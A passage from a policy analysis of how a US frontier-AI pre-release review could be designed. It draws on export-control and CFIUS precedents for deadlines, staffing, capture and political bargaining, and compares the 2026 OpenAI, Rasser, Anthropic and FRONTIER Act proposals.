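More staff would not fix all of the delays. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the last stage while officials waited for the bureau's leaders to settle their policy. Companies that exported mainly to China reported a median wait of 210 days. The others, of which there were only seven, still reported a median of 135. Licences to sell chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

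### How a deadline stretches

Officials can meet a review deadline while a company waits much longer, and the delay often begins before the review period starts. CFIUS starts counting only after it accepts a filing. In 2025, it took about seven days on average to accept a complete declaration. For notices, it took about five business days to comment on a draft and another three to accept the formal version. These waits are short, but they don't include the time companies spent preparing and revising the draft.

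Officials can also rule a file incomplete. CFIUS may reject a notice that lacks information, contains contradictions or no longer matches the deal, and it rejected three in 2025. The number is small, but a company that fears rejection has a reason to answer every question, even when the regulations don't require an answer.

Review systems differ on whether a request for information stops the clock. In export licensing, the clock stops until the applicant answers. In Britain, a formal request from the minister also stops it during an assessment. CFIUS keeps the clock running and normally gives a company three business days to reply. The CFIUS rule is hard on companies, but it prevents officials from gaining time by asking another question on the last day.

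Withdrawal and refiling adds the most time. Companies refiled about a quarter of the notices from 2025, which restarted the review period. If a company withdraws on day 90 because it is still negotiating security terms, then refiles and needs another 90 days, it waits at least six months even though CFIUS has met every deadline. The company agrees to withdraw because the alternative is usually a referral to the President. The extra round is worthwhile if the two sides are close to an agreement, but an AI developer could lose most of its lead over competitors in that time.

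BIS can exceed its 90-day limit. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies, so an exporter has little chance of getting a judge to enforce the deadline.

An AI law could close most of these gaps with a few rules. Officials would have three business days to list missing items, after which the filing would count as complete. They could pause the deadline once, for no more than ten days, while the developer answered questions. They could also extend the review once, by 15 days, if they named the danger they were still testing. The reviewer would report the total time from first draft to final answer, including any refiling.

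### If officials do not answer

Under some review systems, a company can treat silence as permission. An American exporter of certain encryption products can start shipping 30 days after asking the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify them, even if the bureau has not replied. Companies planning a large merger must notify the US antitrust agencies and may usually close the deal after 30 days unless the agencies ask for more information.

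Treating silence as permission forces an overloaded agency to choose which cases deserve its time. It can also lead the agency to weaken that permission. When merger filings surged in 2021, the Federal Trade Commission began sending companies letters warning that its investigation was still open although the waiting period had ended. The companies could close their deals, but at their own risk. An overloaded AI reviewer might do the same, or ask pointless questions to pause the deadline. It might also miss a dangerous model.

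Silence works as a refusal if the applicant needs a document to proceed. An exporter can't ship a controlled item without a licence, so BIS's silence blocks the sale. A British buyer in a sensitive sector is in the same position. This default prevents a dangerous case from going ahead without a decision, but it puts no pressure on the agency to decide. Applicants bear the delay, and no official has to sign a refusal or give reasons for it.

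Silence can also send a case to someone more senior. CFIUS could not agree on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, so it referred the case to President Biden on 23 December 2024, and he blocked the deal 11 days later. Referral works better for ending a deadlock than for clearing a backlog, because a President or cabinet secretary cannot read hundreds of overdue files.

Executive Order 12981 combines these defaults. If another department sends no recommendation within 30 days, BIS may treat it as having no objection, but if BIS itself doesn't respond, the exporter has to keep waiting. Under the 90-day rule, overdue cases should go to the President, but the waits companies report suggest that this seldom happens.

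The notification rule for some AI chips comes closer to guaranteeing an answer. Under the November 2024 version of BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, BIS must post its answer in its online tracking system by day 25. Only a funding lapse, a catastrophe such as extreme weather, or a system failure lasting several days can delay the answer. McClafferty and Mince (2024), in *BIS Clarifies Notification and Licensing Requirements*, report that BIS guidance warned companies not to expect routine approval. The rule has no provision for officials who are still undecided on day 25.

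The best default when a deadline passes without a decision depends on whether anyone can reverse the model's release. For a hosted model, silence should mean clearance, because officials can still restrict the model if they later find a danger. For published weights, the case should go to one named official, who would have ten days to sign a clearance or a refusal with reasons. If that official also failed to decide, the developer could ask a court to order a decision within a few days. Publication would stay on hold in the meantime, so a dangerous model's weights would not be released just because reviewers were short of staff. The hold would also delay developers of safe open models, which is a good reason to keep the extra period short.

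### Why 90 days became 30

The May 2026 draft of Executive Order 14409 set a review period of up to 90 days for its voluntary testing scheme. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had lobbied against the order overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days and was otherwise much the same as the draft.

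Developers' release schedules explain much of the objection to 90 days. Anthropic released new Claude models on six dates between 24 February and 24 November 2025, about one every 55 days. If each had needed a 90-day review, the company would usually have had one or two models waiting for clearance. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 29 days after GPT-5.1. Many of these releases were modest improvements that a sensible law would exempt, but a review period longer than the gap between major models would still be hard to run.

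A long wait also reduces a developer's lead. If Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, a 90-day wait would use up over 40% of that lead and a 30-day wait about 14%. The actual loss would be smaller because, as Rasser argues in defence of a mandatory 30-day review, officials can test a model while the developer is still doing its own tests.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on which danger officials are testing for. They might need three days to get the model running on secure computers, ten for standard tests, and ten for specialists to attack its safeguards. That leaves a week for the developer to fix any problems and for officials to test the fixes and decide. This schedule is tight but workable for hacking, because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded and evaluators can run many tests at once. Thirty days is too short to study whether a model helps beginners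 with laboratory biology, because researchers have to recruit people and watch them work.

Some dangers also take time to notice. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 release, and that one of them said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Evaluators now have better tools and automate much more of the work, but the models they test can also do far more.

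Thirty days is a reasonable standard period if officials can start preparing before it begins. A developer could share an unfinished version a month or two earlier so that evaluators could adapt their tests and begin any slow studies. The formal period would start when evaluators received a near-final version. A 15-day extension would be available if they had found a specific danger but not yet measured it.

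### The staff needed for 40 models a year

A deadline is only realistic if the agency has enough people to meet it. Six leading developers that each released a model every two months would submit 36 a year, and a few submissions from smaller companies would bring the total to about 40. The average number of open cases is the number that arrive per day multiplied by the days each one stays open:

(40 ÷ 365) × 30 ≈ 3.3 open cases

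Suppose each review takes a team of eight for the full 30 days: two people each for hacking, biology and loss of control, an engineer to run the model, and a case manager to write the decision. With an average of 3.3 reviews under way at once, the agency would need about 26 people working on reviews at any time. Staff also take leave, train, build new tests and check whether developers are keeping to earlier conditions. If they spend 60% of their time on reviews, the agency would need about 44 staff in total.

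| Submissions a year | Length of review | Open at once | People on reviews | Total evaluation staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 days | 3.3 | 26 | 44 |
| 80 | 30 days | 6.6 | 53 | 88 |
| 40 | 60 days | 6.6 | 53 | 88 |
| 80 | 60 days | 13.2 | 105 | 175 |
| 40 | 90 days | 9.9 | 79 | 132 |

Doubling either the number of submissions or the length of each review doubles the staff needed, and doubling both quadruples it. The rows for longer reviews assume that the team works throughout. If officials spend the second month waiting for the developer to answer questions, they will have more reviews open at once but not much more work.

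The average also understates what the agency needs on a busy day. If submissions arrived at random, seven or more reviews would be open about 5% of the time, and the agency would need six full teams, or 48 people on reviews, to keep up the rest of the time. Real peaks would probably be worse, because developers often respond to a competitor's release with one of their own.

A longer deadline does not solve a lasting shortage of staff. Suppose the agency can complete 40 reviews a year but receives 80 submissions. After two months, about seven models will be waiting, and a developer that files then will wait two months before anyone starts on its model. After a year, the wait will be a year. The agency must hire people, do less work on each model or require developers to submit fewer models.

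CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is too small for this caseload. In July 2026 Rasser put its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. If all 30 were evaluators who spent 60% of their time on reviews, they could complete about 27 a year. With 40 submissions a year, the backlog would grow by about 13 models annually. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by July 2026, but that total covers its whole existence and includes some Chinese models that were already public.

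*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), which argues for mandatory vetting and was published by the think tank Third Way, gives CAISI's budget as $15 million. Spread over 40 reviews, that is $375,000 each, which would have to cover salaries, secure computers and running the models. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, or $2.5 million per review. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million.

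The National Security Agency and the national laboratories could lend specialists to CAISI. AI systems can also run and score many of the tests, so a team of eight may soon be larger than necessary. But specialists would still have to look for dangers that the standard tests miss, and a person would have to be accountable for the decision. A legislature could reasonably start with 40 to 50 evaluators and adjust the number after a year of cases. It should not impose a 30-day standstill on developers while leaving CAISI at its present size.

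### When a review of a few days is credible

Some dangers are discovered after release and require action in less than 30 days. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review for credible and acute threats, after which officials could issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless they supported it with independent validation and a written decision within 30 days.

Developers probe their own models for months, but Rasser argues that three days is enough for an emergency review because it would check one specific claim against test results the agency already held from its pre-release review. The argument is convincing for a claim like Amazon's in June, because Amazon had a repeatable method and officials had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Evaluators could have tried the method on Fable 5 and then on competing models to see whether it unlocked anything unusual. Seventy-two hours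 from Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter would have ended on Monday 15 June. If the evaluators had found by then what Anthropic later reported, officials could have required a repair without shutting down either model.

A 72-hour review is much less credible for a model that the agency has never tested, because evaluators would spend much of the time on setup and would have no earlier results for comparison. It also can't settle a broad question, such as whether a model makes biological weapons easier to produce. Officials might still restrict the model for a few weeks as a precaution, but they should admit that the danger is not yet confirmed. The agency would also need specialists on call at weekends, which is difficult with a staff of 30.

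The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, uses a 72-hour limit differently. As Sexton describes it, a licensed private auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. The limit applies to reporting a danger the auditor has already found, so it is little evidence of how quickly anyone can test for one.

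Officials sometimes need to grant permission quickly too. During a lapse in government funding, BIS prioritised licence applications that were urgent for national security or for the safety of life and property, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Processing Focusing on National Security, Safety*. Exporters had to include a short justification and send an email. Officials reviewing AI models should offer a similar route, because a hospital network under attack may need a model that they have not finished reviewing.

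## Guarding against capture and political bargaining

Capture and political bargaining can both lead a reviewer to decide cases for the wrong reasons. In capture, a regulator favors the interests of the companies it regulates. In political bargaining, a president or minister trades clearance for something unrelated to the risk, such as money, votes or a concession in trade talks. Fixing capture can make bargaining worse. If a president takes personal charge of a reviewer that has grown too friendly with industry, companies that lose their influence over its staff have a reason to court the president instead.

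### Did exporters capture BIS?

BIS restricts exports but is part of a department that also promotes them. In December 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review of the bureau. His main charge was that it too often put business ahead of national security (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*, 2023). Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of the bureau, said that it saw itself more as an export promotion agency than as a security regulator.

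According to the review, BIS approved licences worth $60 billion for Huawei and $40 billion for the chipmaker SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. In the first three months of 2022, BIS denied only 8% of applications involving these and other Chinese companies on the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had responded to the 2022 figures when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released them. In *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), it said that companies seldom apply when they expect a denial, that most of the licences covered low-technology goods, and that the departments of Defense, State and Energy had taken part in the reviews. It added that a listed company might be only an intermediary in the sale. BIS did not respond to a request for comment on the December review, according to a Bloomberg report in the trade journal AJOT.

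The bureau's reply is a good reason not to infer capture from an approval rate. Earlier administrations had also written much of the leniency into policy. Huawei, for example, faced a presumption of denial only for items that could support 5G networks. The figures for China as a whole don't suggest that officials approved every application without scrutiny. They approved 69.9% of applications in fiscal 2022 and took 77 days on average, nearly twice as long as for all countries, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

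The Commerce Department's inspector general later examined 76 of the 17,801 licences for China that BIS approved over five years. None broke the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If the auditors chose the 76 at random, the share of improper approvals was probably below 4%, though that could still mean up to 700 licences. The audit tested whether officials followed the rules, whereas McCaul had mainly complained that the rules were too weak.

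Disputed cases are more informative because they show what BIS did when other departments objected. The chair of the Operating Committee, who decides most of these disputes alone, is a BIS employee. The table uses figures that BIS gave to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

| Fiscal year | Cases sent to the committee | Decided without consensus | Approved | Denied | Decided against the majority |
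|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 336 | 112 | 66 | 46 | 18 |
| 2018 | 326 | 121 | 66 | 48 | 19 |
| 2019 | 380 | 179 | 123 | 47 | 23 |

The chair went against the majority in 60 of the 412 contested decisions, or about one in seven. These figures come from the first Trump administration, so McCaul was also criticizing his own party. But they don't show whether the chair sided with the exporter in those 60 cases or was stricter than the other departments. About a third of the contested cases ended in denial.

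BIS also has power before and after the vote. It alone classifies products, and if it finds that a sale needs no licence, the other departments may never see it. After the vote, it can change what the departments agreed. The Defense Department gave GAO seven examples of licences that were missing agreed conditions. Defense officials had discovered this only when they looked up old licences as precedents. BIS acknowledged five of the seven cases but considered the conditions unnecessary. Officials in other departments had sometimes recommended denial just to start a formal dispute, which would require BIS to share more information with them.

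The evidence supports a narrower charge than McCaul's. BIS had too much control over what other departments saw and how disputes ended, and it was part of a department with a commercial mission. Nobody has shown that its officials knowingly approved dangerous exports as a favour to companies.

Industry also advises BIS through technical advisory committees. Officials need this advice because companies know what a machine can do and which foreign rivals make a similar one, but the companies have a stake in what BIS decides. BIS has reportedly cut most of its work with the committees since 2025, and half of the companies surveyed by the US-China Business Council (2026) named the lack of meetings as their main procedural problem. Industry can still influence BIS without the meetings, but companies whose executives can telephone a cabinet secretary have an advantage.

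McCaul's bill, the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), proposes a better arrangement. Each committee would have equal numbers of security experts, industry specialists and academics. The committees would meet at least every 120 days, and Congress would receive the minutes within 30 days. A body that reviews frontier AI could adopt the same rules without slowing its reviews much, though committee members would have to sign confidentiality agreements and might speak less frankly.

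### Nippon Steel and the golden share

The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for about $14 billion. Japan is a close American ally, but U.S. Steel is based in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, a state both parties hoped to win in the 2024 election, and the steelworkers' union opposed the sale. Donald Trump promised in early 2024 to block it. In March, nine months before CFIUS finished its review, President Biden declared that the company should stay in American hands, and the union endorsed him six days later.

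CFIUS could not agree whether Nippon's promises would protect the domestic steel supply. Biden blocked the deal on 3 January 2025, and the companies sued, arguing that he had decided for political reasons before the review was complete. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the purchase in June.

Under the agreement, Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028 and gave the US government a golden share, which carries veto rights but no claim on profits. U.S. Steel now needs the President's consent to move its headquarters, change its name, shift production abroad or close certain plants. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant, but it dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the President would use his veto.

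Some of these terms address a real security concern. A veto over plant closures is a sensible remedy if officials fear that a foreign owner will reduce American steelmaking. The company's name has a much less obvious connection to national security. The change of president probably mattered more to the outcome than any change in the risk. The buyer and the plants were the same in June as in January, and Nippon had already offered the Biden administration a veto over cuts in production capacity, although the new terms went further.

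A golden share in an AI developer would give a president more influence than one in a steelmaker. Officials could justify the share as a way to stop the company from moving its model weights abroad. If the terms were as broad as those in the Nippon deal, a president could also use the share to influence which customers the company served or how its models answered political questions.

### Nvidia's licences and the government's cut

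In April 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. BIS lists the restriction among its achievements for the year. Caixin Global (2025) reported that by August the government was willing to license the same chip and asked Nvidia for 15% of the revenue from sales in China. It also reported that in December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received 25% of the proceeds.

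The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids charging fees for licence applications. Nvidia's H200 chips are made in Taiwan, so the administration got around both bans by requiring the company to bring them to the United States for inspection and charging a 25% import duty before they went on to China.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China to case-by-case review, subject to certain security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Nvidia received its first licence, for a small quantity, in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three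 people who said BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. Meanwhile, other exporters were reporting waits of more than six months.

Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was also restricting imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent bring in a limited number, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On 17 November Nvidia announced that it would stop shipping the chips, without explaining why or saying whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

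A serious argument for selling China older chips is that Chinese developers will otherwise switch to domestic suppliers and build an industry that America cannot influence. But the chips also help Chinese laboratories train better models, which is a serious argument against selling them. The 25% payment has no bearing on either argument, because officials had no security reason to demand money for safe sales, and the money would not make dangerous sales safer.

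Officials have also traded controls for concessions from other governments. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. Two months later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in motors and weapons. This bargain is easier to defend than Nvidia's, since American arms makers need rare earths. But BIS had adopted the rule to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, and the truce included no other way to prevent that.

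Senator Elizabeth Warren makes a more serious allegation in the July 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee released. BIS had just given G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, access to advanced chips without a licence. Warren pointed out that Emirati officials and companies had earlier invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. BIS describes its agreement with the Emirates as a technology partnership with strong security conditions. Warren is a political opponent of the President, and the order of events does not prove that BIS gave G42 access in return for the investments, but BIS's decision gives outsiders little information to rule that out.

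### How the same pressures reach AI

In June 2026 the government restricted two of Anthropic's models after Amazon, a competitor, told the Treasury Secretary it had found a flaw in their safeguards. Rasser calls this the very definition of capture, because a private company's unverified claim led to a public decision. The label doesn't fit perfectly, since Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose if the company suffered. A competitor's report can also be true, and competitors are among the few organisations with the skill to find such flaws. Officials should accept these reports but record who made them, ask about any commercial interest and repeat the test before acting.

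The dispute had a political side too. Anthropic had tried to limit how its models were used, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior research official, publicly called Anthropic's chief executive a liar. No public evidence shows that this quarrel caused the June restrictions, and Rasser's argument does not depend on such a link. But a reviewer with open-ended power could make clearance depend on a company's willingness to drop such limits, and the company would have difficulty proving that this had happened.

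Companies have had unequal access to the voluntary American framework. Officials presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August 2026 but did not publish it. Accounts of the guest list differ. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that various smaller companies attended along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays a Semafor report that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the conversations. In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish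 the framework.

Companies that have read the framework can plan their tests and release dates around it, while others must guess or hire somebody who knows it. Open-weight models appear to be excluded, which spares their developers some work, but Nolan found companies unsure whether they could submit one voluntarily. These developers' customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

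The framework also lets officials help choose the "trusted partners" that receive a model early. For a bank or software company, a few weeks with the model that is best at hacking could be very valuable. Nobody has published the list of partners or the selection criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether officials choose partners for their role in security or their political connections.

### A self-regulator for AI

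In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of reviewer in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it.

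The proposed body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models and would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities. Independent experts and open-source representatives would sit on its board, but industry would probably provide most of its funding. At first, developers would voluntarily share models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that could block releases from the start.

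Hassabis would use industry money because testing frontier models takes expensive computers and specialists who can earn far more at AI companies, and Congress has given the government's own testers only a small budget. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed.

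FINRA reduces this danger by giving members of the public more board seats than industry. It also has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them can threaten its budget alone. An AI body might have six members. If they shared the cost equally and one left in protest at a bad result, the body would lose a sixth of its income.

Government oversight would not guarantee good reviews either. Bernard Madoff ran a multibillion-dollar fraud alongside a brokerage that FINRA and its predecessor had regulated for years. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite having its own powers and receiving several warnings from an outside analyst.

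The law may also limit what a private body can do. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators, according to Fortune (2026), and it has no particular knowledge of AI. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the self-regulator FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI reviewer might similarly need an official's approval before blocking a model's release, which would delay every refusal.

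Any reviewer, public or private, will depend on developers for access as well as money. Nguyen and colleagues point out that testers now get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. A tester who publishes harsh findings may worry about losing access to the next model. If the tests run on the developer's computers, the developer may also be able to see the questions. Nguyen and colleagues would put funding and access, including access to internal models, in the same multi-year agreement so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They would fund the safety standards entirely from outside the industry and use companies' money for shared testing tools. A law requiring access would be stronger than an agreement, and running the tests on secure government computers would keep the questions secret, but both would take longer to arrange.

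### Dividing the decision among agencies

Involving several agencies makes it harder for an industry to win over the reviewer, because export officials, soldiers and diplomats answer to different people. This protection fails if one agency controls the agenda. The committee that manages the Entity List can add a company by majority vote, but only its Commerce Department chair can call the vote. In a July 2026 letter, Warren complained that BIS had made no additions since October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023, and cited reports that it had refused to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

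McCaul recommended that the Operating Committee decide every case by majority vote. Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department analyst, would also treat a two-to-two tie as a denial. A body that reviews AI models could adopt majority voting and let any member call a vote. A tie should probably have the same result as a missed deadline, with hosted models cleared and a named official deciding cases that involve published weights.

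Disputes between agencies over an export licence can add about seven weeks to a review, so an AI law would need to require that they be settled within days. Involving more agencies also increases the number of people who could leak a developer's secrets. A divided committee offers little protection against a president who has already made up his mind, as in the case of Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel.

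### Reasons, evidence and judges

Officials find it harder to base a decision on reasons they cannot defend when they must explain it in writing. An AI law could require them to publish an unclassified statement that names the danger, summarises the tests and explains how each condition reduces the danger. It could also forbid any condition that does not reduce the danger, including payments and shares. That would rule out terms like Nvidia's 25% payment and Nippon's promise about a company name. The statement might take a day or two to prepare, and details that would help an attacker could go in a secret annex.

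McCaul's bill would apply a similar idea to is-informed letters like the one Anthropic received. A letter would lapse unless Commerce published it or issued a regulation within 60 days of granting a licence under it. This leaves a gap, because the 60-day period would apparently never start if Commerce never granted a licence.

A company also needs to see the evidence against it. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training range. President Obama ordered it to sell them, and neither he nor CFIUS showed Ralls the evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that the government had deprived Ralls of its property without due process, and that Ralls was entitled to notice of the planned decision, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to respond. The court did not question the President's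 judgement about security, because the law bars courts from reviewing it.

Ralls gained a fair hearing, but it settled with the government in 2015 and sold its wind farms. An AI developer would have a good argument for the same rights because it owns its model. But the ruling in *Ralls* came nearly two years after the President's order, and a frontier model would be out of date by then. An AI law should give the developer the unclassified evidence before a refusal takes effect and perhaps three days to answer it. In an emergency, officials could restrict the model first and hand over the evidence within the same three days.

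The scope of court review matters a great deal. Export-control decisions are largely exempt from ordinary court review, and McCaul's staff knew of no Chinese company that had beaten the government in court over an Entity List entry. The Defense Department had no such exemption in January 2021, when it put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of Chinese military companies that Americans could not invest in. The department's evidence included an award the Chinese government had given Xiaomi's founder. Xiaomi sued, and six weeks later a judge blocked the decision because the evidence was so weak. The department removed Xiaomi from the list in May.

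Six weeks is a long wait for an AI release, but a court decision in that time is still useful, and judges can move faster when a statute requires it. They can examine classified evidence in private, although the company then can't respond to all of it. The main drawback is that officials will sometimes lose a case in which they were right about the danger but could not prove it.

### Reports to Congress and outside audits

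Congress can act on patterns that no single company would see. The 2025 law that requires BIS to report on its end-use checks also covers licence applications involving listed companies in countries under an arms embargo, such as China. The reports must name the exporter and buyer, describe the item, and give its value and BIS's decision. Exporters worry about leaks, and one lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that suing after a leak could not repair a company's reputation. Akin Gump notes that Congress could already request this information, but the law requires BIS to provide it without being asked. That helps only if BIS complies, and in July 2026 Warren was still asking the bureau for its 2024 annual report, which an earlier law required.

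Outside auditors have been better at finding problems than at preventing them. The US Government Accountability Office found that other departments lacked ready access to all the relevant information at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Commerce Department accepted all four of the office's recommendations. But the audit took 16 months, so auditors of an AI reviewer should sample closed cases every quarter. Sampling closed cases wouldn't delay any release, but the auditors would need security clearances and access to developers' secrets.

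### Who pays the reviewers, and where they work next

Rasser would give a new agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms so that no president could replace them all at once. Fixed terms work only if presidents respect them or courts enforce them. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended, although the law allowed removal only for specified kinds of misconduct or neglect. Fixed terms do not slow reviews or expose confidential information, but they make it harder to remove a leader who does the job badly.

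Public funding makes a reviewer dependent on legislators instead of the largest developers. In 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complained that BIS's budget of about $200 million was the price of a few fighter jets. McCaul and two other senior Republicans replied that the bureau would get more only after it reformed. A budget shortfall slows every review. A levy on all frontier developers, with the rate fixed in law, would be steadier than a yearly appropriation, and no company could withhold its share after a bad result. American drug companies have paid such fees since 1992, and drug reviews have become faster. But the regulator negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years, which gives the companies some influence over its priorities.

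Cooling-off rules make officials wait before taking a job with a company they have regulated. The worry behind them is reasonable, since Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a long ban would discourage the specialists an AI reviewer most needs from joining, because nearly all their other good job options are at the companies it tests, and fewer recruits would mean slower reviews. The government could instead require a six-month wait and pay departing specialists during it. By the end, many of the secret test questions they know should be out of use.

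## Running one release through three designs

The powers, deadlines and safeguards in a review law affect one another, so the clearest way to compare designs is to apply each one to the same model release. This section compares three proposals from the summer of 2026. OpenAI proposed compulsory testing without a power to refuse a release, Martijn Rasser proposed an agency that could attach conditions, and Anthropic proposed a regulator that could block a release.

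### What the three proposals would do

Under OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by CAISI before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and concluded that the evaluation would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release.

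OpenAI would also delay the duty until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, but the company wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that first, Khan warns, California's disclosure law could stop applying before any federal test existed to replace it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, looks at first like another notice law. A developer would have to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day of release, and the largest developers would have to hire licensed private auditors to assess them at least every six months. The bill would not require anyone outside the company to test a model before launch.

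But Section 8 of the bill would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This roughly means a material risk that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require written reasons and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at the Commerce Department, but could challenge a provisional order in court only by arguing that the law itself was unconstitutional.

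The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of such a risk. That would make a repeat of the June letter to Anthropic much harder. A future Commerce Secretary might still argue that fear of foreign military intelligence, one of the grounds for that letter, was a separate reason to restrict a model.

Rasser's agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release and match its response to what it found.

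| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditional release, narrower access and fuller logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, classified review and escalation to other agencies |

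The government would carry the burden of proof at every step. A restriction would need a written decision and an independently validated finding, and it would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The 72-hour emergency review would handle dangers reported after release.

Anthropic published its framework on 10 June, two days before it switched off its own models in response to the government's letter. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards. Qualified third parties would test models for the four risks in the framework, and the law would protect developers against political favouritism.

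The framework is more tentative than the essay. Anthropic offers legislators several ways to "block or deter" unsafe models. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Legislators could require the agency to seek these remedies through a lawsuit. They could also bar it from acting on its own view of the risk and instead require a failed assessment by the developer or an outside evaluator, or a fault in the process, such as an evaluator having too little time.

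Anthropic sets no time limit for any of this, and its framework includes regular outside evaluation but doesn't require it before each release. The veto in the example below therefore follows Amodei's stronger version, in which outsiders test the model before release and the agency itself can refuse the release. The 30-day time limit comes from Rasser.

### Where the bills in Congress fit

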